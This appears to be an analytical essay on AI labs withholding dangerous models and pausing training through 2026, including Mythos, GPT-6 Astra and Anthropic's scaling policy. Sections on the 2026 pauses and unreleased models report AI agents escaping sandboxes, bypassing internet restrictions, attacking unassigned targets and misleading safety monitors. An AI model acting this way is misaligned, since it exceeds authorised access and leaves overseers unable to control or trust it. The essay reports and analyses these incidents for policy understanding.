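Every group with a full-size copy of GPT-2 kept it private until one group disagreed and released its copy. The others' restraint then stopped mattering, as in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's model of well-meaning teams. But nobody stood to make much money from a copy, so the groups that held back weren't resisting a great temptation.

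### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it generally tried not to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it attracted an estimated 100 million users within two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the best public models had nearly caught up with it.

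Anthropic had not said publicly that it was withholding Claude, so OpenAI could hardly have followed its example. But Claude may still have influenced OpenAI. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that a rumour about an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI and added to the pressure to launch ChatGPT quickly. If they are right, Claude helped to start the race Anthropic had hoped to avoid, even though it hadn't been released.

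Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had demonstrated in 2021 but not opened to the public. According to CNBC, Google managers told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers from a chatbot would hurt the company's reputation more than a start-up's. Google launched a public chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's release. So two companies had been holding back at the same time, for different reasons, and both stopped after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

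### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was more open the next time it withheld a model. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write working attacks on them, without human help. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives these abilities as the main reason for the decision and adds that Anthropic's safety policy did not require it.

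Anthropic was mostly worried about what customers might do with Mythos. It considered the risk from the model's own misbehaviour very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also warned that, without further progress, its methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic behaviour in much more advanced systems.

Anthropic staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own computers. From April, around 40 outside organisations could also use the model to fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. In the announcement, quoted on Willison's blog, Anthropic said it wanted everyone to have models this capable once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

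Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public, on 9 June. Fable 5 blocks risky requests about hacking and biology and usually passes them to an older, weaker model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Vetted partners got a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic had also filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, and by the time of the release it had a competitor with similar abilities, so its motives are hard to separate.

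The public got access to Mythos 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it and nine weeks after the announcement. Companies always spend some time testing a model before release, so the extra delay was shorter than 15 weeks.

### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model as good at hacking. The first serious competitor took about three weeks. On 30 April, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compares the two models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model had completed it.

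AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May). This gap is weak evidence that Mythos is better, because with so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence is that the newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second, harder simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither simulated network had active defences, so the results don't show how well either model would do against a real company.

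The difference between the two versions also means that Anthropic kept improving Mythos while the public waited for it. A withheld model may therefore keep getting better while rivals try to catch up with it.

Other estimates had put Anthropic's lead at much more than three weeks. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* mentions reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen tests of hacking ability and puts Mythos around seven months ahead of the trend. Both figures might be roughly right for what they measure. But a model seven months ahead of the trend can have a smaller lead over its nearest rival if that rival is also ahead of the trend, as GPT-5.5 was.

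Anthropic had the best information available and still misjudged its lead by at least five months. If it had planned to spend six months on safety work before running a truly dangerous model, OpenAI would have had one first.

Freely available models took longer to approach Mythos's abilities. An attacker needs to find a flaw and then write code that exploits it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that by early June some open-source models were finding flaws about as well as Mythos. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. That was about six months after the announcement, at the short end of Anthropic's estimate. Just Security had predicted in the spring that restricting Mythos would only buy time. An unauthorised group had already gained access to the model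 through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

### Whether OpenAI copied Anthropic

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict limits on hacking, and let vetted security specialists use versions with fewer limits. Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. So if either company copied the other's approach, Anthropic may have copied OpenAI, even though Anthropic was ahead.

OpenAI's caution may also have had little to do with Mythos. In February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had already classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high risk for hacking and restricted it accordingly. The two companies could have become cautious independently, since both saw the same danger and would have faced the same lawsuits and bad publicity if a customer had used their model to shut down a hospital.

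Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* raises the possibility that a company might call a model too dangerous to release in order to advertise its power, or because it doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone. The test results suggest that the warnings about Mythos weren't only marketing, but they can't rule out a shortage of chips.

US government involvement also makes it harder to tell whether a company is holding back by choice. In late April, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how, in June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Obeying an order isn't voluntary restraint, and restricting a model after a private request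 from the White House may be only partly voluntary.

Amodei argues that other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices for commercial reasons. Many people join Anthropic because of one of these practices. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do so. He adds that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the field.

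Recruits can probably spread a practice that costs little, such as publishing test results, but it is less clear that they could persuade a rival to give up a product worth billions. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the same essay, likes the idea but points out that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which encourages others to race as well. He also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so he expects limited benefits if everyone matched them.

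### What Anthropic gave up

On 21 October, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but disadvantaged Anthropic. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him on Mythos: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

That is plausible for the models customers could buy, since for over a month the best one most of them could get was OpenAI's. But Anthropic's staff could use Mythos the whole time, so the company probably gave up much less of its lead in research.

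Anthropic may even have gained ground on its competitors while it withheld Mythos. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* gives two estimates of how much the model sped up Anthropic's own research. Staff informally guessed about fourfold, while Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put it at 1.55 times. At the lower figure, Anthropic would have done about 23 weeks' worth of research in the 15 weeks before the release, though its older models would have provided part of that gain. Meanwhile, competitors couldn't use Mythos for their own research or train their models on its outputs. Just Security thinks this kind of training has helped Chinese companies catch up.

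Anthropic evidently cared about this advantage. When it released Fable 5, it made the model worse at machine learning so that competitors couldn't use it to speed up their work. After an outcry, it switched to less controversial methods.

By August, Anthropic had another model, "Model 2", that was apparently stronger than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plan to release it but wasn't slowing its overall AI development. Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Withholding Model 2 protected the public from its misuse, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would have had no reason to think that Anthropic was doing so.

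### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of hacking ability, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. OpenAI was withholding one dangerous ability while selling the rest of the model, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5.

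This approach works against customers with bad intentions, but not against a model that does something dangerous without being asked. The Next Web reported on 28 September that AISI had tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%.

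The same day, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the closest case so far to the choice the first team would face, because OpenAI was holding back a model that it couldn't get to behave as intended. A few days earlier, OpenAI had also said it would pause both training and tool use for its most capable models.

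Two days after the Reuters report, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced model, and at first gave only some customers access. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with improvements in coding, reasoning and understanding images. xAI had released Grok 4.6 in August and the Chinese company Xiaomi had released MiMo-V2.6-Pro about a week before the news, too early for either release to be a reaction. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had already said in mid-September that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

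A company whose model stays within its limits has no reason to withhold it just because another company's model doesn't, so Google and Anthropic did not necessarily ignore OpenAI's example. To learn whether others would follow OpenAI, an observer would have to know that a second company had a model with the same fault, and then see whether the company released it. Only the companies know whether their models have this fault.

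### Anthropic's hold in November

On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of some new advanced models. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, they hadn't met the standards that the company considered necessary for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it finished testing it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Amodei spoke of "costly delays". (The company had postponed a training run as well.)

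The software engineer who writes the newsletter Tech Trenches is unimpressed. He points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the products its customers were paying for, on time and ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though he concedes that index funds also had to buy them that day. He lists other warnings from AI companies that came within days of a launch or a financing round. He admits he can't prove anyone timed them, and there were so many launches in 2026 that a warning on almost any date would have been close to one.

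The table compares these cases.

| Model | What the public had to wait for | Whether staff could use it meanwhile | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full version, for nearly nine months | Yes | Several groups kept their copies private, but one published after six months |
| First Claude, 2022 | The whole model, for about a year | Yes, for safety research | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
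| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A model of its class, for 15 weeks after staff got it | Yes | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with limits on hacking |
| Model 2, 2026 | The whole model, with no planned release | Probably | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Its full hacking abilities | Yes, under tighter controls | Google limited early access to its next model, perhaps for other reasons |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The whole model, which OpenAI had planned to release in October | Probably only in limited ways | Google and Anthropic released models that may not have had the same fault |
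| Anthropic's newest models, November 2026 | General release, until they meet a higher standard | Yes, with limits on one of them | Too early to tell |

GPT-2 is the only case in which several others clearly had an equivalent model and withheld it, and they had little to gain by releasing it. In the commercial cases, the next company to build a comparable model usually released it with some restrictions. The restrictions were better than no caution, but almost all of these developers kept running their models internally.

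### Fears about unreleased models

Some people who work with unreleased models are frightened of them. On 24 November, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers in safety tests or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and the models had been difficult and at times impossible to control.

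One researcher told Axios that if companies keep making models much smarter, the models will be able to trick them, and many existing safety methods will then stop working, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. Several employees also feared that their executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. People were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The companies were already benefiting greatly from models that the public couldn't use. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude for a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in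 mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other results.

Two dozen anonymous sources are a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, and the most worried people are probably the most likely to talk to a journalist. Still, neither company dismissed the concern in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

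## Pauses in AI training

A developer that keeps a dangerous model internal can still use it to build a better one. Pausing training is a bigger sacrifice because it can also delay the better model. Thousands of people asked developers to pause training in 2023, but no leading company announced that it had done so until three years later.

### The letter of March 2023

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than it for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every major developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the developers didn't agree quickly.

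No large developer agreed to pause. A month earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had written that stopping AI development forever was neither possible nor desirable, but that the leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. The signatories quoted this and replied that the point had come. In May, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI proposed that developers could agree on how much AI capability should grow each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. This was close to what the signatories wanted, but OpenAI didn't offer to start limiting its own development.

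Google, Anthropic and Meta all released stronger models before the end of the year. Musk founded xAI, which released its first model in November.

Altman told an audience in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. For a while, the company was doing roughly what the letter's signatories had asked, though probably not because of the letter. Developers often go many months between their largest training runs, since they also have to test the last model, sell it and prepare data for the next, so outsiders can't easily tell a deliberate pause from an ordinary gap.

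### The summer of 2026

On several occasions in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got past the limits on their training or test environments and interfered with systems they had no permission to access. Both companies then paused some AI training.

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process reinforces behavior that scores well. Many of those tasks involve running code or using other tools, so a model can do damage during training. Pausing reinforcement learning therefore helps prevent accidents with models that already exist, while postponing pretraining delays more capable ones.

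| Developer and period | What it stopped | For how long | What it exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Research that met new security rules |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and tests |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Less risky reinforcement learning |
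| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days at most | Less capable models |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | All its other training, and product releases |

OpenAI announced its summer pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it needed time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Before starting the largest run, it also wanted evidence from smaller runs that its models would behave as intended.

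Immediately after the first incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. In mid-August, many projects involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work. The new monitoring also requires ongoing computing, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes Astra's delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

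Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher still reached a record in mid-August, while the company's largest run was on hold. The hold could have slowed the company's progress despite this record, because a researcher can start a hundred small experiments while one enormous run waits. But the company was evidently continuing to learn how to build better models.

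OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes Astra as the product of the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. The large run that had been paused was for later versions. OpenAI says it also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release, but it hasn't said by how much.

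Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means taking as long as it takes to meet reasonable safety standards. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says nobody can be sure OpenAI or Anthropic will take that long, partly because of market pressure.

Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and had briefly stopped its own tests too. It had also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), most of this training had resumed by then, but some tasks were still awaiting staff review or better monitoring.

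Nolan (2026) calls Anthropic the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause. Anthropic had stopped because of its own incidents, all of them public by 4 August, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so being second doesn't show that it was copying OpenAI. OpenAI also seems to have finished its two-week pause by the time it told the public, in which case no rival could have joined the pause after hearing about it.

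### The answers on 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists Amodei's three proposals: outside evaluators inside AI companies, common limits among developers in democracies, and cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible.

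Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports how quickly the others answered. Within an hour or so Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed early in the afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that the details needed work. (Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which overlooks his signature on the 2023 letter.)

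Anthropic committed to giving the outside evaluators access without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Musk and Hassabis only endorsed the essay. None of the four statements appears to include a training pause, so the commitment that spread was to outside access, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping training.

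Altman did announce one apparent sacrifice. He said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But he may have had another reason to wait, since Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI also wanted to see how investors received Anthropic.

Three days later Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. Berkowitz saw no similar change in attitude in China. By late October the Chinese developer Moonshot was selling Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

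David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know they wanted regulations that suited them or were trying to influence the coming election. He and others also warned that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei accepted part of this argument in his essay, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his reckoning, American developers would have only about that long to spend on safety, even if they all slowed down together, unless China slowed down too.

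### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, after another agent had got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped the training run involved. It later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI would resume the paused work only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then attacking its own defences to look for others. OpenAI said it would never resume training the model involved, even though the training process had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

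OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying this was 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on the day of the incident, and OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so the wider pause must have lasted less than 11 days.

OpenAI seems to have used the pause well. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It would hardly have needed to do this just to look cautious, though outsiders have only its own account of the work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,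 had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year and hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes.

A rival would have had trouble pausing alongside OpenAI. The press reported the pause around 25 September, less than a week before it ended, and OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October. A company that joined the pause and waited for that announcement would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI had restarted. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, slow news of a stop can keep rivals racing. Slow news of a restart also gives a cautious company a reason not to join the next pause.

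As far as anyone knows, no rival joined OpenAI's pause. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before the pause was public, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. OpenAI had stopped training because of a gap in its own network filters, which gave its rivals a reason to check their filters but not necessarily to stop too.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's next pause, by its own account, didn't follow an incident. According to Amodei's November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. So it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails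 in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. One hundred people is roughly 2% of the approximately 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September. Mathur also reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

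Under the other new measure, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. During that time, staff can still use it for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement.

Three of the unreleased models that METR studied finished training between July and October, or about one every six weeks. If all of them had counted as advancing the frontier, the two-week wait would have applied about a third of the time. Researchers would still have had the previous model during each wait, so the company would have lost only the new model's advantage over it.

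Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, delaying all its work by six weeks would have taken up nearly half of that lead. But the company delayed only one stage of one model, and its other research continued. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, at METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would still have made about 1.7 years' worth of progress in a year.

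### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its share offering, which it filed on 26 October. It told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. So it had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei's essay, and possibly within weeks of Sacks's dare. In the essay, Amodei added better alignment as a reason.

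Anthropic's prospectus presented the delay as a risk to investors. According to Yeni Şafak, the company warned that its precautions might let less cautious competitors improve their models faster. The newspaper also reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that stopped training new models would soon have few of the models its customers most wanted. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures.

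Anthropic also warned investors of the opposite problem, that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

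Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings alone are weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Its statement that it had delayed a training run is better evidence, because the company could face legal trouble if the statement were false.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will take in evaluators on its own but won't pace its development unless the whole industry does. The November delay was a small exception, since no rival had to do anything in return. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI automate AI development, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A longer pause would be harder to reconcile with that plan, because a company that tells its shareholders it needs self-improving AI to survive has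 given them grounds to complain if it stops.

### The answers on 30 November

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. The company announced no new pause. It said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It also began publishing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, which it offers as a first step towards a shared measure of progress.

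Anthropic disclosed a delay, and OpenAI disclosed a measurement. Neither company did what the other did that day, but they published at about the same time, so they may not have been responding to each other.

| Developer | Position on slowing down, September | Training pauses it announced afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it and committed to outside evaluators | Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks |
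| OpenAI | Agreed and pledged to match the evaluators | Up to 11 days, after its own incident |
| Google | Agreed with the direction | None known |
| xAI | Agreed | None known |
| Meta | Implied that it was unnecessary | None known |
| Chinese developers | Made no similar call | None known |

"None known" may not mean none. Anthropic's summer pauses were also unknown until they were mostly over.

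A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that OpenAI's safety problems had set it back about as much as Anthropic's delay set back Anthropic. This is plausible, because OpenAI's two training pauses add up to at most three and a half weeks and its largest run was delayed longer. If so, neither company lost much ground to the other, but neither could have counted on that when it decided to stop.

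The same reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop completely and unilaterally. He argued that dropping out is a bad bet if things would go well 80% of the time with Anthropic in front and 60% with anyone else. The earlier example used the same odds, and there dropping out was worse than running the system immediately only if the others were less than 57% likely to wait.

### Whether the delay was real

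Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the fullest case against Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see it start. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, because the company draws its own line between capability research and safety research, and Amodei doesn't mention anyone who checks it.

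Another of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether Anthropic had sacrificed anything. It might have finished pretraining several models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on reinforcement learning, as in the ordinary gap that followed GPT-4. The company also has a strong incentive to keep its chips busy. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, most of it under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is roughly $5 to $7 billion every six weeks, whether or not it uses the chips.

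The newsletter also objects that Anthropic kept releasing products. Opus 5.5, for example, came out ten days after Amodei first called for pacing. Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk before the listing, and to everyone else as a sign of responsibility 11 days after the listing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the essay. Even allowing for purchases by index funds, investors don't seem to have considered the six-week delay a serious loss.

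Still, the prospectus is evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity, and Tech Trenches concedes the company probably did move something. One of StanislavKrym's readers expected a whistleblower to come forward if Anthropic was secretly racing ahead. Another thought Amodei would gain little by faking a pause now, since he would risk the company's reputation for a few weeks' progress. The same reader wouldn't rule out a fake pause in the last few months before superintelligence, when cheating could win the race. If that reader is right, even an honest delay in 2026 gives rivals little reason to trust a later one.

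Amodei partly agrees with people who doubt companies' promises. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and wants a law. He adds that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whose access could let them compare the planned date of the training run with the actual date. METR couldn't have done this during its 11 weeks at the company, because it finished on 29 October, before the run was originally due to start.

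## Promises to stop, and what developers and governments say they would do

In 2026, rivals usually learned of a training pause too late to join it. With a written promise, they can see in advance whether the pause depends on what they do. An unconditional promise to stop reassures cautious rivals, but rivals who want to win also learn from it that they can. A promise to stop only if the others do avoids this problem, though someone still has to stop first.

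### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. By AGI it meant AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better than even chance that the project would succeed within two years. It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety.

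If every later team made this promise and kept it, the first team could take as long as it liked. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that if existing trends continued for only another year or two, they would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". By that forecast, OpenAI might already have to act on its promise. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, how close that rival is, and whether OpenAI is ahead anyway, and it has kept competing with Anthropic.

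### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions that dangerous abilities would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its precautions.

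People later disagreed about whether the promise had been unconditional. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that it clearly had been, because Anthropic could easily have written that it would stop only if others did. Anthropic now describes the old policy in much the same way. But the early versions contained exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent precautions. A careful rival could have guessed from these exceptions that Anthropic might not keep the promise under strong competition.

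Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, when it adopted *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. But every developer can use this argument at the same time, including the careless ones, since few companies consider themselves careless.

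Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Over a year earlier, Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had argued for treating such commitments more loosely, like the first version of a product that a company releases early, tries out and keeps improving. He expected the early versions to be vague and poorly justified, but thought this approach might be the fastest way to develop precautions that work.

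That may be a good way to develop precautions, but a rival deciding whether to wait needs to know what Anthropic will do in six months. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, about once every four months. Most of the changes were small, but some weakened requirements just before they would have applied. In May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it decided that the standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It said the model abilities in question didn't justify that much protection.

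### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them could delay a model, but they apply only to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to bring further acceleration.

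| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
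| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | Nothing specific |

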